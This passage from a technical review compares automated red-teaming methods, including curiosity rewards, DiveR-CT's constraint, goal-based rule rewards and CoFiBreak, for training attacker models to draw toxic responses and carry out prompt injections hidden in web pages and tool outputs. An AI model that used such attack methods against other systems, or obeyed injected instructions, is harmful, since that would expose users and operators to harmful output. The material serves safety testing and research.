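| "I finished the novel, so tell me who did it" | (5, 12) | 63 / (5 × 13) = 0.97 |
| "Write a quiz about the last chapter" | (4, −3) | 0 / (5 × 5) = 0 |

A simplified Self-BLEU is enough to score wording. Four of the new prompt's nine pairs of neighbouring words occur in earlier prompts ("I finished", "finished the", "so remind" and "remind me"), as do two of its eight three-word sequences. These shares, 0.44 and 0.25, average 0.35, so W is −0.35. The full measure also uses longer sequences and makes some corrections.

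For meaning, the standard cosine similarity of two embeddings u and v is

u · v / ( ‖u‖ ‖v‖ )

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The three similarities average 0.64, so M is −0.64.

If the new prompt gets a harm score of 0.9, its total is 0.9 − 0.35 − 0.64, or −0.09, before the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. Once the prompt is in the history, an exact copy would have a W of −1 and an M of −0.73. Its harm score would still be 0.9, but its total would fall to −0.83.

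Hong and colleagues' printed formula for M squares both lengths, which makes no difference if every embedding has a length of 1. But with the embeddings above, the similarity to the first prompt would be 24 / (25 × 25), or 0.04, and a near-copy would look almost unrelated. The printed formula also adds up the similarities over the whole history. Yet Hong and colleagues describe both novelty scores as lying between 0 and 1 in size, which would be impossible for a sum over thousands of similar prompts, so they presumably took an average. With an average, according to *DiveR-CT*, novelty stagnates as the history grows.

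### Casper's reward for variety within a batch

Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) had tried a related idea in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, which presents a method for testers who do not yet know what kind of failure to look for. The testers sample the target's outputs, label them to train a judge, and then train an attacker against that judge. To discourage the attacker from repeating itself, Casper and colleagues added a reward for distance between the prompts in each batch, measured using the target's own internal representations of those prompts.

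The target was GPT-2-xl, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the attacker was the smaller GPT-2-large. A standard classifier rated fewer than 1% of the target's unprompted sentences as toxic, compared with an average of 31% of its responses to prompts from two separately trained attackers. Without the variety term, the attacker's prompts consisted almost entirely of two common words, and none of the target's responses were toxic.

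Hong and colleagues used this method as one of their baselines. They describe it as rewarding variety in the target's responses, but Casper and colleagues write that they compare the target's embeddings of the prompts. Under both descriptions, the comparison covers only the current batch, so an attacker can earn the full reward by writing the same 64 dissimilar prompts in every batch. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is why the baseline repeats itself over a whole training run.

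### The first experiments

Hong and colleagues used the smallest version of GPT-2, with 137 million parameters, as both the attacker and the reference model, and trained the attacker with PPO. The baselines were Casper's method, plain reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and two methods from Perez and colleagues that involve no training. One of these two instructs the model to provoke a toxic reply, and the other adds examples of prompts that have worked.

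The first test targeted a version of GPT-2 tuned on film reviews. The attacker received the first four words of a review and added up to ten tokens, and the target continued the text. The second test targeted two models tuned to follow instructions, GPT2-alpaca and Dolly-v2-7B. The attacker saw three ordinary instructions from a public dataset and wrote a fourth. Hong and colleagues ran every method with three random seeds.

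The judge was a hate speech classifier, which gives each response a probability of being toxic. Hong and colleagues report success at thresholds from lenient to strict, counting every prompt that the attacker wrote during training. They measure variety only among prompts that pass the threshold, so that failed prompts can't make an attacker look varied, and average the results over 100 samples of 100 prompts each. They later tested three more targets, including one that generates images.

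| Target | Prompts | Success with curiosity | Variety with curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 tuned on film reviews | 100,000 | About the same as the other trained attackers | Higher |
| GPT2-alpaca | 40,000 | Higher than plain reinforcement learning | Higher |
| Dolly-v2-7B | 40,000 | Higher than plain reinforcement learning | Higher |
| Vicuna-7B | 120,000 | Comparable, with Casper's method higher | Higher |
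| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 120,000 | Comparable, with Casper's method higher | Higher |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (images) | 10,000 | Comparable to plain reinforcement learning | Higher |

They also report 196 prompts that drew toxic responses, by a classifier's reckoning, from a version of Llama 2 tuned to avoid them.

The gain in variety is consistent, but its main measures, Self-BLEU and the cosine similarity of embeddings, are the same quantities the novelty terms reward. The result therefore shows that the attacker can optimise its reward without its attacks succeeding less often. It is weaker evidence that the attacks vary in ways the reward doesn't measure.

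Two other findings are more independent. On Vicuna and GPT-3.5, Hong and colleagues counted distinct prompts whose responses passed a strict threshold of 0.9. The curiosity attacker found about 50,000 against each target, and they reported around 500 for the baselines. Casper's method drew toxic responses more often, but many of its prompts were identical. Counting distinct prompts is a weak test of variety, since changing a single word makes a prompt distinct, but the baselines mostly failed even this test.

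On Dolly, the curiosity attacker also drew more varied toxic responses from the target than any baseline did, although its reward included no term for variety in responses. This suggests that the new prompts did more than reword one request. Hong and colleagues did not sort the responses by kind of harm, so the result does not show how many kinds the prompts exposed.

### Which parts of the reward matter

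Hong and colleagues also used the film-review target to compare their method with simpler ways of getting variety. Raising β gave more varied prompts but fewer toxic responses, as Perez and colleagues had found. No value of β matched the full method on both variety and toxicity.

They then raised the sampling temperature from the usual 0.7 to 2.0, which makes the probabilities of the possible next tokens more even. The prompts from plain reinforcement learning became more varied, but were still far less varied than the curiosity attacker's at 0.7. A higher temperature, like the entropy bonus, makes the attacker more random without taking into account what it has already written.

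Testing the reward terms separately gave this picture:

- The entropy bonus alone slightly improved success and variety of meaning, but left variety of wording unchanged.
- The reward for new wording improved both kinds of variety. An attacker that has to avoid its earlier phrases apparently changes its subject to some extent as well.
- The reward for new meaning also improved variety.
- All three terms together gave the most variety, with success about equal to that of the other combinations.

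From these results, Hong and colleagues conclude that methods with a memory of earlier prompts do better than methods without one. The comparison supports this conclusion for this target when the entropy bonus is small. At an entropy weight of 1, success dropped considerably because the judge's scores hardly affected what the attacker wrote. Under the formula for the best attacker, with λ at 1 and β at 0.001, an attack that always succeeds is only about 2.7 times as likely as an equally natural one that always fails.

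### Did exploration also raise success?

The most surprising result was the higher success on GPT2-alpaca and Dolly, because a penalty on repetition should lower success by pushing the attacker away from prompts that work. Hong and colleagues suggest that effective prompts were harder to find for these targets, so the attacker gained more from searching widely.

This explanation is plausible. If one prompt in a thousand succeeds at first, a batch of 128 has only a 12% chance of containing a success, and in the other batches the attacker can learn little from the harm scores. A novelty reward at least keeps it trying different prompts. The runs against GPT-3.5 fit this explanation. Hong and colleagues trained the plain attacker with four seeds. In two runs it found prompts that worked and repeated them, and in the other two its prompts stayed varied but mostly failed. Plain reinforcement learning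 was also unreliable, with the four runs producing 11, 39, 69 and 8,395 distinct prompts above the strict threshold.

Even so, the evidence that curiosity raises success is weak. Hong and colleagues write that their method beat the baselines at every threshold on both instruction-following targets, but then describe Casper's method as achieving similar quality, so the clear advantage is over plain reinforcement learning. On Vicuna and GPT-3.5, with three times as many prompts, their method's success was only comparable to that of the baselines. A reward that reliably made attackers more successful should have helped there too, especially as Hong and colleagues found those targets harder to attack.

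The researchers' measure of success may also have favoured fast learners. They counted every prompt written during training, including the early failures, and trained every method for as long as the first one took to reach an average reward above 0.9 for ten epochs in a row. A slower method would have had less time to catch up. They don't say which method finished first, so the size of this effect is unknown.

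The gain also cannot be credited to novelty alone, because the full method adds both an entropy bonus and two novelty terms to plain reinforcement learning. Hong and colleagues tested these additions separately only on the film-review target, where the entropy bonus by itself slightly raised success. They did not do this for GPT2-alpaca or Dolly, so some of the improvement there could come from added randomness.

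Later work has not found that variety and success generally rise together. In *ToxiPrompt*, Lee and Lee (2026) describe a persistent trade-off in which methods that make prompts more varied often make the responses less toxic. *Active Attacks* reports that reinforcement learning methods designed for variety still often collapse to a few kinds of attack, because an attacker that has found high-scoring prompts has little incentive to explore elsewhere. Both papers introduce competing methods, so their authors had an interest in pointing out these weaknesses. Still, their accounts agree better with the results on Vicuna and GPT-3.5 than with those on Dolly.

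### The weight on novelty

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the novelty weights need tuning, and that the right values may depend on the model or the task. Without tuning, novelty can dominate the objective. In the library example, the near-copy that worked had a total of −0.09. Suppose the attacker instead asks a question that shares no word sequences with earlier ones and has an average cosine similarity to them of 0.10, and the chatbot answers it properly, for a harm score of 0.02. Its total is 0.02 − 0.10, or −0.08. At weights of 1, the harmless question therefore scores slightly higher than the successful attack. At weights of 0.1, the totals are 0.01 for the harmless question and 0.80 for the near-copy, so the reward strongly favors making more near-copies.

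Hong and colleagues tried several weights on the film-review target and found that 1 worked best for both novelty terms. They think this is because the novelty scores then cover about the same range as the harm score. They used the same weights in all their experiments, which is some evidence that the method does not need retuning for each target. But all the attackers were versions of one small model, and in every test the judge scored a single broad kind of harm. For other settings, they suggest adjusting the weights automatically or using an algorithm that prioritizes the harm score over novelty.

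## What should count as a new attack?

Hong and colleagues counted a prompt as new if its wording or its embedding differed from those of earlier prompts. Testers may care more about other differences, such as whether an attack asks for something else, uses another strategy or gets a different kind of harmful response. In the library example, suppose the attacker has already written "I finished the book, so remind me who did it". Its next attack could be new in several ways:

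| Next attack | Wording | Strategy | Intent | Harm in the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I've read to the end but forgot the culprit's name" | New | Same | Same | Same |
| "Write a quiz about the last chapter, with answers" | New | New | Same | Same |
| "I finished the book, so remind me who borrowed it last" | Nearly the same | Same | New | New |

Seven of the ten pairs of neighbouring words in the request for the borrower's name also occur in the original attack, so a reward for new wording would give that request the lowest score, even though it is the most useful discovery.

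Rewarding attacks for producing different responses is a noisy way to find new harm. A chatbot that samples its words at random can answer the same prompt differently each time, and two quite different answers may reveal the same ending. The novelty rewards below all compare attacks with each other, although one method also checks each response for a particular harm.

### Measuring variety across a set of attacks

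To compare attackers, researchers summarise the variety of each one's attacks in a single number. Self-BLEU does this for wording, and a higher score means more repetition. *DiveR-CT*, which builds on Hong's method, averages Self-BLEU over sequences of two, three, four and five words, then subtracts the average from 1 to get a diversity score. Roughly, a score of 0 means that every sequence also occurs in another attack, and a score of 1 means that none does.

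The usual measure of variety in meaning is mean embedding distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity of two attacks' embeddings, averaged over all pairs in the set.

But an average can hide clusters. Suppose one attacker writes 50 copies of the false claim to have read the book and 50 copies of the quiz, and the similarity between the two is 0. Of the 4,950 pairs, 2,500 have a distance of 1 and the rest have a distance of 0, so the mean is 0.51. Another attacker could get the same mean with 100 different attacks, each at a distance of 0.51 from all the others.

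The Vendi score separates these cases by estimating how many distinct attacks a set effectively contains. To calculate it for n attacks, put the similarity of every pair into an n-by-n table, with 1s on the diagonal, and divide every entry by n. The eigenvalues of this table, λ₁ to λₙ, add up to 1 and show how evenly the set spreads over independent directions. The score is

exp( −Σ λᵢ · log λᵢ )

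For two attacks with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s) / 2 and (1 − s) / 2. If s is 0, both are 0.5 and the score is 2. In the earlier example, the claim about the book and the claim about the story had a similarity of 0.96, so their eigenvalues are 0.98 and 0.02 and their score is 1.10. They count as little more than one attack. The 50 claims and 50 quizzes score exactly 2, while the 100 different attacks score about 20.

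The Vendi scores in *DiveR-CT* are all below 1, apparently because the paper divides them by the sample size of 1,000 attacks. If so, 1,000 successful attacks from plain reinforcement learning amounted to about 10 distinct attacks by meaning and about 4 by wording.

A measure of wording can also miss a collapse. In his co-trained arm, Tava measured the distance between attacks on the same intent in two ways. Mean embedding distance fell by almost half, from 0.211 for the untrained attacker to 0.109 at iteration 24. The other measure was 1 minus the share of three-word sequences that two attacks have in common. It was 0.95 at the first iteration and stayed within 4% of that value, even as most of the training attacks came to use the same opening.

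The measure was already close to its maximum when training began, and a shared opening or plan barely lowers it. Two 60-word attacks that share only a four-word opening have two three-word sequences in common out of 114 different ones, so their distance is still 0.98.

### Comparing with the nearest earlier attacks

A novelty reward has to score each new attack against everything the attacker has written so far. Hong's reward for new meaning uses the average similarity to all earlier prompts, and *DiveR-CT* argues that this stops working as the history grows.

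Suppose the history contains 999 prompts, and the attacker finds an outlier whose similarity to each of them is 0.1. Once the attacker has written it, the history contains 1,000 prompts. An exact copy then has an average similarity of

(999 × 0.1 + 1) / 1,000 = 0.101

The copy therefore earns almost as much novelty reward as the original. Even the hundredth copy has an average similarity of 0.18, so it earns more than a new attack with an average similarity of 0.2. An attacker that finds one unusual prompt can keep collecting the reward by repeating it.

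Hong's reward for new wording avoids this weakness because it counts a word sequence as repeated if any earlier prompt contains it, however many other prompts there are. But it cannot detect when the attacker repeats an outlier in different words.

The repair in *DiveR-CT* is to compare the new attack only with its nearest neighbours, the k earlier attacks most similar to it:

M(x) = −(1/k) · Σ cos(x, x′)

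where the sum runs over those k attacks. With k at 1, the similarity of the repeated outlier jumps from 0.1 to 1. With k at 16, the number that *DiveR-CT* uses, it rises to (1 + 15 × 0.1) / 16, or 0.16, when the history contains one copy, and reaches 1 when it contains sixteen. The attacker can return to an idea a few times before the reward for it runs out. With the average over all prompts, the history would need about 800 copies before the similarity reached even 0.5.

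Plots of the attacks' average embeddings during training show Hong's attacker moving mainly in one direction, while the *DiveR-CT* attacker scatters more widely. The two methods also treat harm differently, so the plots do not isolate the effect of the neighbours.

A direct test varied only the number of neighbours. GPT2-alpaca, which Hong and colleagues had also attacked, served as both attacker and target, and each run produced 512,000 prompts. A harm threshold kept the success rate between 68% and 69% in all three versions, so differences in success cannot explain differences in variety. Higher values in the table mean more variety, and the figures after ± are standard errors over three runs.

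| Measure of variety | 1 neighbour | 16 neighbours | All earlier attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU diversity | 0.837 ± 0.015 | 0.834 ± 0.024 | 0.792 ± 0.025 |
| Vendi score, wording | 0.899 ± 0.071 | 0.964 ± 0.014 | 0.896 ± 0.055 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.388 ± 0.013 | 0.391 ± 0.022 | 0.411 ± 0.012 |
| Vendi score, meaning | 0.113 ± 0.001 | 0.123 ± 0.012 | 0.117 ± 0.009 |

*DiveR-CT* concludes that 16 neighbours work best overall. Using 16 gives the highest Vendi scores, but using one gives slightly higher Self-BLEU diversity. Comparing with all earlier attacks gives the highest mean embedding distance, which is expected because that version rewards nearly the same quantity. None of the differences is much larger than its uncertainty.

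Adding the 16 neighbours to Hong's method also raised all four measures compared with a version of that method with a similar success rate, but each gain was again about one standard error or less. The flaw in the average is clear from the arithmetic, but these experiments give only weak evidence that fixing it changes the attacks much. The gains may be small because the reward for new wording stayed in place throughout and already prevented the most obvious repetition.

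### Embeddings mostly register the topic

Even with the right neighbours, the reward depends on which attacks the embedding places close together. In *CoFiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether similarity depends more on what an attack asks for or on how it asks. They combined 50 intents from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, with five strategies from a collection called Déjà Vu and nine from another called PAP. A language model wrote an attack for each combination, and the researchers compared pairs of attacks using two embedding models.

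| Strategies | Embedding model | Same intent and strategy | Only the strategy differs | Only the intent differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Déjà Vu | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.717 | 0.649 | 0.347 |
| Déjà Vu | text-embedding-3-large | 0.684 | 0.595 | 0.401 |
| PAP | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.705 | 0.607 | 0.392 |
| PAP | text-embedding-3-large | 0.682 | 0.553 | 0.388 |

Changing the strategy lowered mean similarity by 0.07 to 0.13, while changing the intent lowered it by 0.28 to 0.37. An attacker rewarded for distance between embeddings would therefore gain two to five times as much from a new intent as from a new strategy.

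This might be useful for an attacker that chooses its own intents, like Hong's, because it pushes the attacker towards new subjects. However, a new subject is not always a new harm. If the library's attacker asks for the ending of a different novel, the embedding will probably change a good deal even though the fault is the same. When the experimenter supplies the intents, the measured variety of the attacks may mostly reflect the variety of the experimenter's list.

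The size of the effect depends on the attacks and the embedding model. Tava's experiments used a third embedding model, and the untrained attacker's attacks on different intents were only about 10% farther apart than its attacks on the same intent (0.232 vs. 0.211). The attacks in Song's test came from a model told to combine a given strategy with a given intent, and this instruction may have made the request stand out more than in an ordinary attack.

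### Removing the intent

To compare strategies alone, researchers can remove the part of the embedding that identifies the intent. In the made-up embeddings below, the first two numbers represent the attack's intent and the last two represent its strategy.

| Attack | Embedding | Similarity to the top row | Similarity without the first two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim, asking for the ending | (6, 0, 2, 0) | 1 | 1 |
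| Quiz, asking for the ending | (6, 0, 0, 2) | 0.9 | 0 |
| False claim, asking for a borrower's name | (0, 6, 2, 0) | 0.1 | 1 |

With the full embeddings, the quiz looks like a near-copy of the false claim, and the request for a borrower's name looks new. Removing the intent from the embeddings reverses both results.

Real embeddings have no entries reserved for intent, so researchers have to estimate the relevant directions from examples. If u is one such direction, with a length of 1, the corrected version of an embedding v is

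v − (v · u) u

With several directions at right angles to one another, the same subtraction applies to each.

With this correction, the reward ignores intent, so it doesn't encourage the attacker to request anything new. The variety of intents has to come from another source.

### Goals first, attacks second

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) get this variety with a method developed at OpenAI that generates the intents, which they call goals, before training the attacker. In one version, a language model sees a few example goals and writes 200 more. In another, a language model turns each attack in an existing dataset of human red teaming into a goal.

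The language model also writes a criterion for each goal. For example, if the goal is to make the target recommend daily exercise, the criterion is that the response urges daily exercise. During training, a judge model checks whether the response meets the criterion, and its probability of answering yes becomes the attacker's reward. Beutel and colleagues call this a rule-based reward. Because each criterion is specific to its goal, a harmful response of some other kind does not meet it.

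The attacker receives each goal with a simple example attack, which usually fails. A separate reward keeps the attacker's first attempt fairly similar to the example. Because different goals come with different examples, this reward discourages the attacker from using one successful attack for every goal.

Beutel and colleagues still found that attacks on different goals followed much the same pattern, so they let the attacker make five attempts in a row at each goal during training. After each attempt, the attacker is told whether the attempt succeeded and whether it was too similar to previous ones, and all the attempts remain in its input. Hong's attacker, by contrast, is not given the history that determines its novelty reward.

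From the second attempt onwards, the attacker earns a novelty reward of

1 − max cos( s(x), s(x′) )

Here x′ ranges over the attacker's previous attempts at the goal, and s(x) is the embedding of x with the goal removed. Beutel and colleagues use the example attacks in each training batch to estimate which directions to remove. These examples also have their own style, so removing those directions may remove a little of the style along with the goal.

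This is a nearest-neighbour reward with k = 1, and the history is too short for novelty to stagnate. But the reward compares attempts only within a goal, so an attacker could earn it in full by using the same five styles for every goal.

Beutel and colleagues noticed that the attacker could also gain variety by adding arbitrary text, so they penalized length. The total reward is the product of the scores for success, similarity to the example, stylistic novelty, and length, leaving out any that do not apply to an attempt.

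### Testing the two-step method

In both experiments, Beutel and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo as the target and models without safety training, about the size of GPT-3.5, as the attackers. They trained three versions of each attacker and gave it ten attempts at every test goal.

The experiment on harmful content used 5,000 goals for training and 654 for testing. Half of the success reward came from the goal's own criterion and half from OpenAI's moderation classifier, which flags several kinds of unsafe text. The success rates below use the classifier alone. Variety is the mean embedding distance, and style variety is the same measure with the goals removed.

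| Attacker | Success | Variety | Style variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with an example attack | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Hong's curiosity reward | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Goals, one attempt at a time | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Goals, with novelty across attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Goals, with novelty of style across attempts | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

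Every version of the two-step method gave more varied attacks than Hong's curiosity reward, and on average more successful ones. The comparison is not quite a fair test of the curiosity reward, because its history included only the last ten batches here. Its success rate also varied widely between runs, with an error of 42 percentage points. Rewarding novelty in style alone raised style variety from 0.38 to 0.48, but this gain is smaller than the error of 0.14 on the lower figure.

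Beutel and colleagues also read some of the attacks. To them, those from the curiosity method looked fairly uniform even though the variety score seemed high.

The more serious problem is that the attacks mostly missed their goals, so varying the goals did not guarantee varied harms. Judged by each goal's criterion, the attacker that made one attempt at a time succeeded 15% of the time, and the attackers trained on sequences of attempts succeeded only 3%. Plain reinforcement learning and the curiosity reward scored 0% and 1%, but neither had been trained to meet the criteria. An attack that got the top score from the moderation classifier earned half of the success reward regardless of its goal, and the attackers often earned only that half.

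An ablation with one run per version also suggests that most of the improvement in variety came from the example. Without the reward for staying close to the example, the rule-based reward produced about as little variety as plain reinforcement learning.

The other experiment tested prompt injection. The attacker's goals included making the model add a link, answer an unrelated question or reply in a particular style. No general classifier can recognise success at all of these, so the rule-based reward was the only measure, and the attacker had to pursue the goal it was given. Beutel and colleagues trained the attacker on 4,664 goals with instructions hidden in web pages, and tested it on 1,102 other goals with instructions hidden in the output of software tools.

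The untrained attacker succeeded 2% of the time. Training raised this to 32% with one attempt at a time, 42% with novelty across attempts and 35% with novelty of style. Overall variety was between 0.20 and 0.23 for all four attackers, which suggests that most of it came from the goals. Style variety was 0.78 without training, 0.56 with single attempts, 0.50 with novelty across attempts and 0.62 with novelty of style. The errors on the two lowest figures were about 0.15, so the ranking of the trained attackers by style variety is uncertain.

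The novelty reward had a clearer benefit within each sequence of attempts. Attackers trained with it produced more varied attacks as the number of attempts grew. Attackers trained without it did not, even though they were also told to try something different.

### Rewarding rare strategies

Song and colleagues also fix the intents in advance and remove them from the embeddings, but they add a direct reward for using uncommon strategies. Their attacker and target were both versions of Llama 3.1 8B. For each of 416 training intents, the attacker wrote 28 scripts, each containing all the attacker's messages for one conversation, and learned from them using GRPO. The attacker could earn the novelty rewards only for scripts that drew a sufficiently harmful response.

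To score strategies, a language model labels each message in a script with any of seven broad strategies, such as gradual escalation or role play. It has to quote the words that justify each label, and the system discards labels whose quotations do not appear in the message. The labels give each script a profile. If one message uses role play and four use gradual escalation, the profile is 20% role play and 80% escalation. The reward is

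Σ p(k) · log( 1 / q(k) ) − 0.3 · Σ p(k) · log( 1 / p(k) )

where p(k) is strategy k's share of the script's profile and q(k) is its average share among the eligible scripts for the same intent. The first sum is large when the script uses strategies that are rare in the group. The second is a mild penalty for mixing strategies.

In the library example, suppose the false claim makes up 80% of the group's profile and the quiz makes up 20%. A script that uses only the claim earns a reward of log(1/0.8), or 0.22, and one that uses only the quiz earns log(1/0.2), or 1.61. A script that uses both equally earns 0.92 − 0.21, or 0.71. The reward for the quiz falls as the quiz becomes more common, which discourages the attacker from settling on any one strategy. But a fixed list does not cover strategies that nobody has named, which Song and colleagues list among the method's limitations.

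Two further rewards compare embeddings to keep the attacker from reusing the same persona or template within a strategy. One compares each script with the most similar eligible script in the current group. The other compares it with the 16 nearest scripts from recent training steps, as in *DiveR-CT*, but with the intent removed from the embeddings. Song and colleagues remove it with LEACE, which changes the embeddings so that no linear formula can identify the intent from them. They first fit LEACE to ten attacks on each of 104 other intents, and every 20 steps during training they re-estimate which directions to remove. They acknowledge that the embeddings may still contain some information about intent that a linear method cannot detect.

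The test of the reward's parts used 30 intents from HarmBench, with five attacks on each. Variety here is half the mean embedding distance between attacks on the same intent, without any removal.

| Version of the reward | Attacks that succeed | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 66.7% | 0.259 |
| No reward for rare strategies | 57.3% | 0.235 |
| No embedding rewards | 60.0% | 0.177 |
| Embeddings compared only within the group | 59.3% | 0.223 |
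| Embeddings compared only with recent steps | 54.0% | 0.214 |
| Intent not removed | 70.7% | 0.220 |
| Shared word sequences in place of embeddings | 60.7% | 0.260 |

Removing the intent raised variety from 0.220 to 0.259, while the number of successful attacks fell slightly, by 6 out of 150. The embedding rewards mattered more for variety than the reward for rare strategies, although a measure based on embeddings probably favours them. Rewarding new word sequences produced as much variety as rewarding distance between embeddings, but the attacks succeeded somewhat less often. Wording can therefore work as a training signal even though it failed as a measure in Tava's experiment.

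Success also fell when Song and colleagues removed either kind of novelty reward, which is surprising because the attacker then had fewer objectives. The novelty rewards may have helped it find better attacks by widening its exploration, as Hong and colleagues suggested for their own results. With so few attacks, the drop could also be due to chance differences between training runs.

The full HarmBench comparison covered 159 intents and ten attackers. The CoFiBreak attacker and SEMA, an earlier attacker trained only for success, both had an ASR@10 of 98.1% against Llama 3.1 8B. With the intents removed and attacks on all intents pooled, the variety score was 0.363 for CoFiBreak and 0.197 for SEMA. TROJail, another earlier attacker, scored slightly higher than CoFiBreak at 0.366, but its ASR@10 was 80.5%.

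Removing intents from the variety measure moved Song's attacker from seventh of the ten to second. The score of another attacker, ADV-LLM, fell from 0.308 to 0.089, so most of its apparent variety came from the list of intents it had been given. Removing intents is reasonable when every attacker receives the same list, but it also brings the measure close to the quantity that Song's attacker was trained to increase. The test is therefore only partly independent, even though it used a different embedding model from the one used in training.

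## How can harmfulness and variety be balanced in one objective?

Hong and colleagues add harm and novelty together with fixed weights. Some later researchers use a gate, which rewards novelty only in attacks that are harmful enough. Others use a constraint, which sets a minimum level of harm, usually on average, and otherwise rewards only variety. The choice of rule can determine which attacks the attacker learns to write.

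### The same attacks under different rules

Suppose the attacker in the library example can write three attacks. Attack A is the false claim to have read the book, which works well but is no longer new. Attack B is a quiz about the last chapter, which gets the ending a little over half the time. Attack C is a question about the library's opening hours, which is new and harmless.

| Attack | Harm | Novelty | Sum, novelty weight 1 | Sum, novelty weight 2 | Gate at 0.5, novelty weight 1 | Gate at 0.5, novelty weight 2 |
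|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 1.30 | 1.10 | 1.30 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 1.75 | 1.15 | 1.75 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A weighted sum lets the attacker trade harm for novelty at a fixed rate. At a novelty weight of 1, B comes first, which is probably what testers want, but at a weight of 2, C, the harmless question, does. B wins only at weights between about 0.88 and 1.67, and testers can't work out this range in advance because the scores change during training. Some attacks can't come first at any weight. If B scored 0.5 for both harm and novelty, it would need a weight above 1.33 to beat A and below 1.13 to beat C.

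With a gate at 0.5, C earns no novelty reward and ranks last at any weight. But the gate gives full novelty credit to an attack that scores 0.51 and none to one that scores 0.49, and few judges are that precise. The attacker also earns no novelty reward until one of its attacks passes the gate, so novelty can't help it find a first success.

Now suppose the rule is to maximise average novelty while keeping average harm at 0.5 or more. An attacker that could produce only A and C could satisfy this by writing A about 53% of the time and C about 47%, since 0.53 × 0.9 + 0.47 × 0.05 is 0.50. Nearly half of its output would be harmless. If it could also produce B, the best mix would be 90% B and 10% C, which raises average novelty from 0.53 to 0.63. In both mixes, the more harmful attack keeps average harm at 0.5 despite the harmless one.

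### A weight that adjusts itself

*DiveR-CT* uses an average constraint of this kind. It keeps the KL penalty, the entropy bonus and both novelty rewards from Hong's objective, though it compares meaning only with the nearest earlier attacks. It takes the harm score out of the reward and makes it a requirement. If N(x) stands for everything left in the reward and h for the required level of harm, the attacker maximises

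E[ N(x) ] subject to E[ R(y) ] ≥ h

To solve this, the method introduces a Lagrange multiplier μ, a number that is never negative, and works with

E[ N(x) + μ · ( R(y) − h ) ]

The attacker's updates increase this quantity, and separate updates to μ decrease it. When average harm is below h, the part in brackets is negative on average, so μ rises; μ falls when average harm is above h.

At any moment, the attacker is still training on a weighted sum, with μ as the weight on harm. In the example with h at 0.5, B scores higher than C when μ is above 0.6 and lower when it is below. A harm weight of 0.6 is equivalent to a novelty weight of 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67, the switching point found earlier. Testers no longer have to find that point, because training moves μ towards it.

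The preprint of *DiveR-CT* gives the update rule. Leaving out momentum and an upper limit on μ, each batch changes it by

μ ← μ · exp( 0.2 · μ · v )

where v is the shortfall, h minus the batch's average harm. The multiplier starts at 1. If h is 0.7 and the first batch averages 0.3, then v is 0.4 and μ rises to e^0.08, or 1.08. If μ is 1 and a batch averages 0.8, it falls to 0.98.

Only 0.1% of the untrained attacker's prompts succeed, so μ climbs quickly. In one plotted run, it hits its upper limit and stays high for roughly the first 200 of 2,000 steps. The attacker therefore learns mainly from the harmfulness reward at first, and novelty counts for more once its attacks begin to succeed.

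After that, average harm and the multiplier rise and fall in waves, with the multiplier slightly behind. The three attacks suggest why. The best choice switches from C to B as μ rises past 0.6, so a small change in μ can greatly change what the attacker should write. *DiveR-CT* describes the waves as useful, in the belief that each one works as a small reset, in which the attacker drifts away from attacks that work and later returns to harm with new topics. The experiments don't compare runs with and without the waves.

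The paper argues for a constraint on the grounds that testers hardly care whether an attack scores 0.96 or 0.83. A constraint on the average doesn't quite express that indifference, because the attack scoring 0.96 still earns 0.13μ more and its surplus can offset other attacks that fall below the threshold. The paper's first formula requires every attack to meet the threshold, but the preprint says that this is hard to implement and that red teaming does not need such strict control over each output.

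### Results at equal success rates

GPT2-alpaca is both the attacker and the target, as in the test of neighbours. An attack succeeds if a classifier gives the response a probability above 0.5 of being toxic. Because less successful attackers often look more varied, *DiveR-CT* compares methods at similar success rates. The researchers produced less successful versions of the curiosity attacker by lowering its weight on harm from 1 to 0.4 and 0.3. All the variety measures cover successful attacks only, and higher values mean more variety.

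| Attacker | ASR | Self-BLEU diversity | Vendi score, wording | Mean embedding distance | Vendi score, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.885 | 0.037 | 0.004 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| Curiosity, harm weight 1 | 0.868 | 0.570 | 0.526 | 0.360 | 0.076 |
| Constraint, h = 0.9 | 0.869 | 0.746 | 0.728 | 0.378 | 0.110 |
| Curiosity, harm weight 0.4 | 0.692 | 0.802 | 0.559 | 0.363 | 0.084 |
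| Constraint, h = 0.7 | 0.686 | 0.834 | 0.964 | 0.391 | 0.123 |
| Curiosity, harm weight 0.3 | 0.444 | 0.829 | 0.767 | 0.355 | 0.083 |
| Constraint, h = 0.5 | 0.485 | 0.843 | 0.969 | 0.402 | 0.128 |

The constrained attacker has the higher Self-BLEU diversity in every comparison. At an ASR of about 0.87, it leads by 0.176, with standard errors of about 0.05 on each score. At the lower success rates its lead shrinks to 0.032 and 0.014, which is about the size of the errors. The *DiveR-CT* preprint also reports the share of three-word sequences that are distinct. On this measure, the constrained attacker leads by 0.555 to 0.444 at the highest success rate, but the curiosity attacker leads by 0.673 to 0.648 at the middle one.

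A more practical advantage of the constraint is control over the success rate. The constrained attacker's ASR came within about 0.03 of h every time. Strictly, h sets the average toxicity score rather than the success rate, but the two will be close if the classifier scores most responses near 0 or 1. With a weighted sum, finding the weight that gave a particular success rate took trial and error. The curiosity method's ASR dropped from 0.69 to 0.48 when the nearest-neighbour reward was added and the harm weight stayed at 0.4.

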